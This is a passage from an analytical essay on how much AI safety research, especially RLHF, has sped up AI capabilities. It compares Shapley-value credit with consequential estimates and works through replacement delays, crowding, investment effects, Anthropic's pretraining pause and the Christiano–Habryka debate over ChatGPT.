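| Company, team, rival | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Company, rival, team | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The formula gives the same answer. The safety team adds something only when S contains the company and nobody else. That case has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3!, or one sixth, so the team's share is one sixth of 12, which is 2. Yet the team had no effect, because if it had never existed, the company would have used the rival's method and lost nothing.

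A project with a small share of the credit can also have a large effect. If twelve groups were all indispensable to twelve weeks of capability progress, each would be credited with one week, but removing any one of them would lose all twelve weeks. So the effect of stopping a project can't be inferred from its share.

The positive share may be what a critic wants when assigning blame. *Shapley values* describes a case in which ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person can truthfully say that the others would have done it anyway, which leaves nobody to blame. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the blame.

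The essay goes further and argues that people should use Shapley values to decide what to do. In its example, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work separately on projects worth 10 each, for a total of 200. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who maximise their shares will work separately, which is better. But it is better only if everyone switches. If one person leaves while the other nineteen stay, the joint project collapses and the total falls from 100 to 10. A consequential account gets both cases right, provided that it is applied to the decision being made, whether that is for all twenty to switch or just one.

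The rule is also easy to manipulate. If the company in the first case presents itself as two indispensable divisions, each of the three contributors gets 4 weeks, and the company's combined credit rises from 6 weeks to 8. A safety team can reduce its blame by naming more potential rivals. If it counts as one of five interchangeable suppliers, its share falls from 6 weeks to 0.4. The rule also gives 2 weeks to a rival whose method nobody used, which is odd in an account of what happened, but leaving the rival out puts the safety team back at 6.

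Calculating Shapley values also requires finding v(S) for every possible group of contributors. Three contributors can form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and thirty can form more than a billion, only one of which has actually occurred. Ho and colleagues could calculate Shapley values because they had fitted an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, its data and its date. No such equation has a term for a safety team. An analyst who could estimate v(S) for every group would already know the effect of removing the team, and averaging that effect with the team's effects in other groups would only obscure it.

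### The 100% rule

In life-cycle research, the 100% rule is the principle that footprints should sum to the world total. Besides the double-counted diesel, Finnveden and colleagues cite refineries as a reason to reject the rule. A refinery makes diesel alongside 10 to 15 other products, and if analysts split its emissions among those products in different ways, the results may sum to too much or too little.

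This problem would arise immediately in research, because contributors would choose their own rules. If the safety team calculates its share of the blame by spending and the company uses Shapley values, they accept blame for 0.3 and 6 weeks, leaving the other 5.7 weeks unassigned. A paper, the software library that implements it and the finished model might each be credited with the full 12 weeks.

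A narrower version of the rule covers only "final products", which people consume directly and don't use to make anything else. A released model may not qualify, because developers also use models to produce training data for new ones. Finnveden and colleagues expect final products to be hard to identify even among ordinary goods.

Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. They therefore shrank the separate gains in proportion on a logarithmic scale, so that an improvement worth a factor of 2 alone would count as about 1.6. The shares then fit the measured total, but this method spreads the overlap across all the improvements, regardless of which ones overlapped.

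A body dividing up a limit should keep an entry for "unexplained", or the listed contributors will be assigned everyone else's share. Even then, checking that the shares add up to the total catches only bookkeeping errors. All four rules pass this check despite giving very different answers. The separate effects also pass it in the case with a rival, where removing the company loses 12 weeks and removing either supplier loses none.

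### How big safety research is, and who draws on it

Recent estimates of safety research's share of papers at the main conferences are fairly close. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three of the same conferences and reports 6.1% for 2025 and 8.3% for 2026, though one of the three hadn't yet taken place in 2026. Across all the years it covers, it counts 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on training models to behave as intended and 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities.

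Broader definitions give much larger figures. ETO's statistics imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide between 2019 and 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked only at generative AI, included work on reliability, and divided each paper among its authors' institutions. It found that safety and reliability made up 14% of academic output and 20% of corporate output between January 2020 and March 2025. Silva describes the definitions given to the language model as the study's main design decision, and the spread from 6% to 20% supports this. None of these figures measures a share of capability progress, since a field that publishes 6% of the papers could contribute a great deal or almost nothing to capabilities.

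There is less evidence on how much capability researchers use safety work. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers on the safety of language models influence more than four scientific fields on average, including materials science and the arts, but this measures the breadth of their influence rather than their effect on capabilities. The most useful study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), built a network of 185,384 papers around two language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2023 and traced who cited research on interpretability and analysis. Most citations came from outside that field, although this was also true of other fields.

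Mosbach and colleagues then examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which were mostly popular datasets, models and methods. An automated label marked 22 of the 50 as highly influenced by some interpretability work. They concluded that interpretability probably didn't drive the most influential work. They found more influence among less-cited papers. Over a third of the papers outside the field that drew heavily on its ten most-cited works proposed new methods. Their definition of interpretability covers any attempt to understand language models better, so much of this research had little to do with safety.

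Citations also don't show whether a work was used or cited out of courtesy. An engineer may cite the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism that helps language models continue patterns, because it inspired a new design or because reviewers expect to see it. Mosbach and colleagues found that papers cite influential interpretability work mostly as background. They also asked 138 researchers and practitioners the consequential-accounting question of whether the field would have progressed without interpretability findings. Most thought progress would have been slower but not impossible, and those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than the others did.

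Capability progress also contributes to safety research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* used a language model to score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. More capable models had substantially strengthened 33% of them, and 2.7% could not have reached their central result without the most advanced models. Among the most-cited quarter, the figures were 48% and 7.3%, so the overall figures understate how much influential work relied on capable models. Nobody appears to have scored capability advances by how much each one needed safety research.

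## Estimating what one decision changes

Without records of how much past capability advances depended on safety research, an estimate of what a decision changes has to start from the decision and work forward. Suppose a safety team is deciding whether to spend a year developing a training method and then publish it. The method would improve models directly, but another group might find it later anyway. The team's effort also adds less if many others are working in the field, and labs may lack the chips to use the result. On the other hand, a better product may attract investors and make rivals hurry. If the team doesn't take on the project, it will spend the year on something else, which might help capabilities more.

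A consequential account needs an estimate for each of these steps. All the figures for this team are illustrative.

### The direct gain and the replacement delay

A method can improve a product much less than it improves small experiments. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models two losses. Only part of a small-scale gain carries over to large models, and only part of that is real value rather than better scores on a convenient measure. If the team's method improves small experiments by 8% and each loss halves the gain, the real gain is 2%.

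Take that 2% as a gain in pace, so that the field makes 2% more progress each month than it otherwise would. Suppose also that another group would have published the same method 12 months later. The team's decision then affects the pace for 12 months. In that time the field gets through 12.24 months' worth of progress, which puts it 0.24 months ahead, or about a week. After that, the pace would have been the same either way, so the field stays a week ahead. As a formula:

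speed-up ≈ gain in pace × replacement delay

A critic who assumes that nobody else would ever have found the method will add a week to the estimated lead every year. After ten years, the critic will blame the team for ten weeks instead of one.

Many methods give a one-off gain rather than a faster pace, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose the method immediately puts models 12 weeks ahead. Most capability levels that the field would have reached during the next 12 months now arrive 12 weeks early. But once the other group publishes, the world without the team also has the method and catches up. A level reached two years later arrives on the same day in both worlds, unless the temporary lead sped up other research or attracted funding. An analyst therefore has to specify which capability level matters and roughly when it is expected.

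The replacement delay is also uncertain, and its average can be far from its most likely value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others would have taken 3 months, a 40% chance of 12 months and a 10% chance of five years. The average is 12.3 months, and nearly half of it comes from the 10% chance of five years. An analyst who used the most likely delay, 3 months, would estimate a speed-up of less than two days.

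### Crowding

Ten per cent more researchers don't produce 10% more progress. Some of them duplicate each other's work, they compete for the same chips, and they move on to weaker ideas when others have taken the good ones. A simple way to represent this is to make the pace of progress proportional to effort raised to a power below one:

pace ∝ effort^0.3

With 10% more capability effort, the pace rises by a factor of 1.1^0.3, or about 3%. Now suppose that safety work is 30% as useful for capabilities as work aimed directly at them. The same number of extra people, working on safety, add only 3% to the effective effort, and the pace rises by 1.03^0.3, or about 0.9%. (The exponent and the usefulness are both 0.3 here by coincidence.)

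In a field with 1,000 capability researchers, 100 safety researchers would bring forward a year's progress by about three days. One more safety researcher would bring it forward by about another 46 minutes, and one more capability researcher by about another two and a half hours.

A forum debate about capabilities externalities includes a very similar estimate, apparently by Christiano, since a reply mentions the writer's early work on human feedback. He guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He also guessed that an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because of crowding and the importance of computing power.

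The crowding model doesn't confirm this, because an exponent of 0.3 is the guess of 3% written as a formula. It does show how much the estimate could vary. A tenth of all researchers is a ninth of the number working on capabilities, which raises the model's estimate from 0.9% to 0.99%. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be about 1.7%. Christiano called the argument rough and said people should look at the facts of each case.

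### Evidence on labour and computing power

Companies that use AI for AI research now provide some indirect evidence about the exponent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

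Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from that doubling to the research labour behind it. Capabilities depend on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Because it is uncertain how much of the doubling comes from AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the software speedup, which implies 4 to 9 times as much labour when squared.

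Under the same assumptions, 10% more labour makes software improve 4.9% faster. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times implies that software supplies between a half and two thirds of normal progress, so the overall pace rises by 2.4 to 3.3%. This supports the 3% figure better than the crowding formula did, because it relies on assumptions about how research works rather than a guess about the total.

It is probably too high for headcount, though. Cotra puts today's labour uplift at perhaps tenfold, because researchers have already used up some of the easier improvements. She means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every one. She points out that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person, so a given percentage increase in staff should increase speed by a smaller percentage.

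The assumption that labour and chips matter equally is also open to doubt. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, and labour is not a separate input. In this model, halving the growth in computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Taken literally, the model implies that a safety team with no chips of its own can't speed up anything, however good its ideas. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable. A modified forecasting model that gives most of the weight to chips suggests that cutting a company's research computing to a tenth would slow its progress about sixfold (80% range: 3.5 to 8).

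A speedup in one part of research is also a poor measure of the speedup in the whole. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding at Anthropic need not mean equally faster research. In the discussion of that analysis, one commenter considers a team that spends half its time on coding. If the other half is a strict bottleneck, the team can't more than double its output, even if coding becomes instant. The same limit would apply if a safety team published a useful coding tool.

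The METR evidence has large gaps because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns so far. If that holds, an exponent based on past data may understate the effect of more effort in 2027.

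### AI agents and the replacement delay

If AI speeds up research in general, it should also speed up whoever would have found the team's method next. At twice the old pace, a 12-month delay becomes 6 months, and the speed-up from the method falls from a week to under four days. With METR's figure of 1.4, which includes other labs, the delay is eight to nine months and the speed-up is about five days. If finding the method takes mostly thinking and coding, and a rival gets Cotra's tenfold uplift, the delay is about five weeks and the speed-up is less than a day.

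This is inferred from the pace of research, as nobody appears to have measured replacement delays directly. Also, when progress is twice as fast, four days contain about as much of it as a week used to, so fewer days may not mean a smaller effect on how capable models are when safety researchers get to study them.

If companies keep more of their methods to themselves, a published safety paper may save rivals more time than it would have when they published more. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

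### Chips, investors and rivals

The supply of chips limits what labs can do with a new method. If the safety team runs its experiments on chips that its company would otherwise have used for capabilities, the project also slows capabilities work, an effect that is easy to overlook. A full account subtracts the progress those lost experiments would have made from the progress the new method adds.

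Effects on investment could matter more than everything discussed so far. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will increase spending in steps, releasing products to see what they earn before spending more. A method that makes a product more profitable can therefore make the next increase come sooner or be larger. Ekvall notes a similar effect for new energy technologies, where one investment improves the technology and so leads to others. He adds that this indirect effect can sometimes be very large.

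A rough calculation shows why. The forecast that ronbodkin uses has computing power growing by about 180% a year. At that rate, buying 2% more chips than planned puts the stock of chips a week ahead of schedule. If chips and software contribute equally to progress, capabilities are three or four days ahead, half the effect of the method itself. No one could detect a 2% change in investment among everything else that affects the market, let alone trace it to one paper. The investment that followed ChatGPT was much larger.

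The extra spending counts in full only if manufacturers can make more chips. When factories are already at capacity, one company's extra purchase leaves fewer chips for others, so progress shifts between companies more than it speeds up overall. Similarly, a successful product may frighten rivals into spending more or releasing models sooner, but only if they weren't already going as fast as they could.

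Models of AI progress often leave these reactions out. ronbodkin's model and the one it builds on both fix the growth of computing power in advance, which ronbodkin defends as reasonable over about two years. That assumption may be good enough for forecasting a date, but such a model would be nearly useless for judging whether a popular chatbot sped up AI by attracting money.

### What people would have done instead

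In the crowding model, 100 safety researchers sped up progress by 0.9%, assuming they would otherwise have left AI altogether. If all 100 would have worked on capabilities instead, progress without the safety team would have been 2.9% faster than with only the original 1,000 researchers. In that case, their working on safety slows progress by about 2%, or a week a year.

If safety work is 30% as useful for capabilities as capability work is, the net effect on capabilities is zero when 30 of the 100 people would otherwise have worked on capabilities. A safety team that hires mostly from capability teams may therefore slow AI down even if several of its papers speed it up. But this holds only if the jobs its hires leave, or never take, stay empty. If the capability team hires 30 equally good people instead, its work is not reduced, and the net effect depends on what those 30 would otherwise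 have been doing.

The work a project displaces matters only for the decision to start the project, because the team has already spent the year by the time it chooses whether to publish.

### Rare, large contributions

An obvious objection to the under-1% estimate is that an average is a poor guide to the few results that change a field. In the forum debate, one participant replied that some of the most valuable ideas come from safety researchers, and gave Christiano's own work on human feedback as an example. If one result in a thousand accounts for most of the effect, knowing that a typical safety researcher contributes 46 minutes doesn't help much.

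An average of past effects can badly underestimate the expected effect of a paper, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose safety researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, which together bring progress forward by three days, or between four and five minutes per paper. Suppose each paper also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing progress forward by 90 days. That adds an expected 13 minutes per paper, three times the ordinary effect. But there would be a 37% chance that no such paper appeared in ten years, and anyone estimating from that decade would then leave out the larger part of the risk.

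Christiano answered that capability researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that the field has consistently overrated such ideas relative to spending more on larger models. He thought safety-minded people had plausibly accelerated AI, but almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, especially through OpenAI's work on GPT-3. Those people set out to advance capabilities, so he didn't consider the acceleration a side effect of safety research.

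Another participant argued that if capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and the two groups are equally able, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would raise the pace of capabilities progress by less than 10%. For safety research to raise it by more than that by accident, it would have to be better at advancing capabilities than research designed to do so.

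That is a good argument about a whole field in a typical year. It is weaker about a single method, because research aimed at one problem does sometimes solve another, and a critic in a similar exchange complained that reasoning this way ignores information people already have. Historians of RLHF, for example, know who wrote which paper and what companies did with it. Analysts should start from the average when they know nothing else about a project, and should otherwise base the estimate on the project's specific history.

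### Six weeks at Anthropic

At the end of November 2026, a decision at Anthropic gave forecasters a chance to estimate a decision's consequences in days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

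The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's modelling, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate. Both descriptions can be right, because six weeks is a lot for Anthropic to give up in a close race with other companies, even if dangerous AI arrives only a few days later as a result.

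The group's forecasts come from its AI Futures Model, which works roughly like this:

1. It tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power and software efficiency as in Cotra's calculation. Computing power follows a fixed schedule.
2. It sets the effective compute at which AI could replace a company's human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways of doing this, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, on revenue, or on how much AI speeds up engineers, which is the one they prefer.
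3. As AI gets better at coding and at judging which experiments are worth running, it speeds up software research. Better software then raises effective compute, which improves the AI again.
4. The forecasters run the model with many different combinations of inputs. To judge a policy, they compare when the milestones arrive with and without it, and report the median difference.

A pretraining delay does little in a model of this kind because research continues. Anthropic's researchers keep working with their best existing model, and the delayed run can use whatever they discover in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to make developers wait before training. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training leads to rapid catch-up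 only if it ends suddenly and progress can return to roughly where it would have been. Anthropic's delay had a planned end and left research running, so much of the lost progress should be recoverable.

The replacement formula gives a rough estimate of the remaining loss. The company's researchers go 42 days without the help of a better model. If that model would have raised the pace of progress by 5 to 7%, they lose 2 to 3 days. This calculation works backwards from Lifland's answer and is far cruder than the AI Futures Model, but it shows that the answer depends on how much the missing model would have sped up progress. With a 20% speedup, the loss would be more than eight days.

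Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a rule that its researchers must wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this shorter wait to slow AI progress more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps the rule, because it applies to one model after another while AI is speeding up its own development. His median estimates are that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The similar results suggest that nobody made a large mistake in running the model, but they can't show that the model is right, since both estimates share its assumptions.

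The model's forecast had just proved badly wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. The forecasters responded by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. They also looked for the assumptions that had caused the error, but reached no firm conclusions.

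A model can be a year out on a date and still estimate a difference well, because the same error affects the world with and without the decision. This error doesn't fully cancel, since the forecasters had underestimated how much AI helps AI research, which determines what a company loses when its next model is late. The estimate of 2 to 3 days may well be about right, but the published uncertainty about AI's contribution to research is much larger than that one-day range suggests.

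A commenter under StanislavKrym's post noted that, besides delaying the training run, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If it moved a tenth of its capability researchers, its own progress would slow by about 2%, or eight days over a year, under the crowding model (again assuming safety work is 30% as useful). On these numbers, moving the researchers would slow Anthropic more than the training delay that made the headlines.

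### Ranges, and the input that matters most

The safety team's answer of "about a week" needs a range. One way to get it is to choose a low and a high value for each input, then change one input at a time and see how far the answer moves. The table's central case assumes a 2% gain in pace, a 12-month replacement delay, no effect on investment and no displaced capability work. For the gain and the delay, there is a one-in-ten chance that the true value is below the low value and a one-in-ten chance that it is above the high value.

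| Input | Value tried | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | | 7 days |
| Gain in pace | 1% | 4 days |
| | 4% | 15 days |
| Replacement delay | 4 months | 2 days |
| | 36 months | 22 days |
| Investment | 2% more chips | 11 days |
| Displaced work | Capability work worth 3 days | 4 days |

The replacement delay affects the answer most. Setting every input to its unfavourable value would give an extreme total that is very unlikely to occur, so it is better to vary all the inputs at once. If the gain and the delay are independent, and each is as likely to be above its central value by a given factor as below it (a lognormal distribution), the speed-up has an 80% range of 2 to 27 days. The median is still a week, but long delays pull the average up to 12 days. Someone adding up the expected effects of many projects needs the average, because the median would leave out about 40% of the expected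 speed-up.

The analyst should also vary the model's structure, which can matter more than any range of inputs. ronbodkin's forecast moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to June 2027, depending on how fast AI improves at choosing research that has real value and doesn't merely score well. METR's different ways of analysing the same benchmarks produced anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Redoing the estimate for the safety team with a one-off gain instead of a faster pace reduces the speed-up two years later from a week to nothing.

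Under the practical test from Plevin and colleagues, the team doesn't need a better estimate if it would publish at either end of the range. If it would publish at 2 days but not at 27, it should find out more about the replacement delay, which accounts for about 70% of the spread between those figures. The team could look up how long a second group took to publish similar methods in the past, or ask people at other labs whether they are already working on this one. Spending another month measuring more precisely how much the method improves models would help much less.

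## Applying both accounts to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Critics blame RLHF for speeding up AI more often than they blame any other safety method, and its history is unusually easy to follow. One of its main developers has also argued publicly, with numbers, about how much difference it made.

### From video clips to a chatbot

RLHF took its modern form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a score to maximise. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

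P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

After about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. People compared clips of the robot, and each clip had a score. Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores, while people continued to compare new clips.

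The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers gave two reasons for helping people communicate their real objectives to AI systems. It would ease the worry about systems pursuing the wrong objectives, and it would let engineers use reinforcement learning on many more tasks. Both benefits come from the same mechanism. A company can use people's comparisons to train a model to avoid insults and invented facts and to give answers that customers find useful, and the reward model combines these preferences in one score.

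Christiano and colleagues said they followed the approach of earlier papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

Christiano described the next few years in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post. He tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, while former members of his team were applying it to the company's commercial models.

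The result was InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built it from GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
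3. The model practised on 31,000 prompts, and training pushed it towards answers with high reward scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the imitation model, because otherwise it could learn to produce odd text that the reward model happened to overrate.

Much of the later dispute is about how much the second and third steps add to the first.

ChatGPT followed at the end of November 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a sibling of InstructGPT, but RLHF was only one of its differences from GPT-3. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had built it on GPT-3.5, a previously unannounced updated model. OpenAI had also trained it for conversation and put it on a free website.

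### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note written soon afterwards, pointed out that these results should interest people who care only about capabilities.

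The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied material, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when told to be offensive, and it was no less biased. It also gave shoplifting tips when asked. During training, the researchers had prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness.

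Some of the model's other abilities got worse, which the team called an "alignment tax". The table shows how the largest models scored with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
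| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column is for InstructGPT itself. The team mixed some text like GPT-3's original training data into the third step, which recovered much of the loss.

An analyst would find InstructGPT mostly a step backwards if they defined capabilities by tests like these, but a large step forwards if they defined them by what customers want. Christiano relies on this distinction when he argues that RLHF does little for the capabilities that make AI dangerous, and that it speeds up AI mainly by making products more useful and therefore more profitable. If he is right, most of the speed-up has to come through investment.

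An attributional account can use the same results. The original training of GPT-3 used 3,640 units of compute, the imitation step 4.9 and the reinforcement step 60, so a rule that divides credit in proportion to compute gives reinforcement 1.6% of the credit for InstructGPT.

A rule based on preferences gives it far more. On the reward model's scale, winning 85% of comparisons means a lead of 1.73 points over GPT-3. InstructGPT also beat the imitation-only model about 73% of the time, a lead of 1.02 points. That gives the reinforcement step 59% of the improvement over GPT-3. (The figure is rough. The same arithmetic puts GPT-3 with examples in its prompt slightly ahead of the imitation model, whereas the contractors' ratings put it behind.)

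### Christiano and his critic

In his post, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that engineers had other ways to fix the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more to companies over time, but thought that would also give more people a reason to develop it. He also argued more generally that a small group of safety researchers is unlikely to speed up the field much by accident.

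A critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied in the comments. Christiano later added a footnote mentioning "Oliver's comments below", which suggests the identification. The critic couldn't understand how anyone could say this just after ChatGPT, when RLHF was "approximately the only difference" from GPT-3. He also doubted that others would have done the work, because by his count a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities lab setting up its own RLHF. The gap was nearer two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

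The critic was wrong to claim there was only one difference, because the model had also changed to GPT-3.5. His point about rivals is stronger, though DeepMind's Sparrow is an exception. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists it with ChatGPT and Claude as a prominent chatbot that used RLHF.

Sparrow suggests that DeepMind could have supplied RLHF before long if OpenAI had dropped it in 2021. But Sparrow can't show what would have happened without the original work, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had moved to DeepMind. The critic made a similar point when he asked for examples of RLHF teams that weren't "directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement.

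The evidence is mixed on how soon another group would have done the original work. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, which suggests that another group might have taken years to develop the method. But Ouyang and colleagues list other groups that had used human feedback for translation, dialogue and story writing. The method also did little for the language models of 2017, so a group that reached the same result in 2019 might still have been ready for GPT-3 in 2020.

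Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something just as good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

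### From $10 billion to a few weeks

The critic first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano found this unreasonable, partly because he was thinking of a much smaller total. They then worked through the numbers, nearly all of which were guesses.

| Step | Figure | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact (critic) | At least half | Attributional |
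| Extra investment due to ChatGPT (critic) | $10 billion | Consequential, without allowing for a later substitute |
| All AI investment in 2023 (critic) | $200–500 billion | A total |
| Variation in that total due to products (critic) | $50–125 billion | Attributional |
| Increase in investment (Christiano) | 2–5% | The $10 billion divided by the total |
| Resulting speed-up (Christiano) | 1–2 weeks, or less than 1 if the increase lasts one year | Consequential |
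| Delay if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT (Christiano) | 1–4 weeks | Consequential |
| Extra harm per dollar (critic) | 3–5 times | A correction to the consequential estimate |
| Speed-up from ChatGPT (critic) | 8–16 weeks | Consequential |

To defend the $10 billion figure, the critic guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depends on how well products do. He calculated that half as between $50 billion and $125 billion, so ChatGPT would account for 8 to 20% of it. He thought this reasonable for the biggest AI product in years. But dividing up the variation can't show how much people would have invested if OpenAI had released nothing.

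Christiano had complained that this way of assigning effects would add up to far more than 100% once someone included Google's decisions, better chips and OpenAI's existence. He later pointed out, in the critic's favour, that when causes are independent, their variances must add up to 100% of the total variance, but their effect sizes needn't add up to any particular total. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it up or down by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The hundred effects add up to $1,000 billion, but in any one year many of them cancel out.

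The critic therefore made his own estimate look harder to defend than it was. If his $50–125 billion is a standard deviation, an effect of $10 billion explains 0.6 to 4% of the variance, not 8 to 20%, which leaves room for many other causes with effects just as large. This answers Christiano's complaint, but it is no evidence that the true figure was $10 billion. The calculation also assumes that the causes are independent, and ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 almost certainly were not.

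Christiano's conversion from money to time looks about right. If computing power grows by 180% a year and chips and software contribute equally, as assumed earlier, 2 to 5% more chips would bring capabilities forward by four to nine days.

The critic's multiplier is harder to check. He argued that money attracted by ChatGPT would go towards artificial general intelligence more directly than most AI spending does. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The critic reached 8 to 16 weeks partly by adding a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. But user numbers measure the product's popularity, and investors might have become just as excited about another product a few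 months later.

Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and wanted to ask how much investment had moved forward, and by how long. He thought GPT-4 would have gotten people's attention if ChatGPT hadn't. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT attracted an extra $10 billion a year in investment, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect, then releasing ChatGPT added about $3 billion in total. This correction applies only to the decision to release ChatGPT. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so GPT-4 isn't evidence of what would have happened without RLHF.

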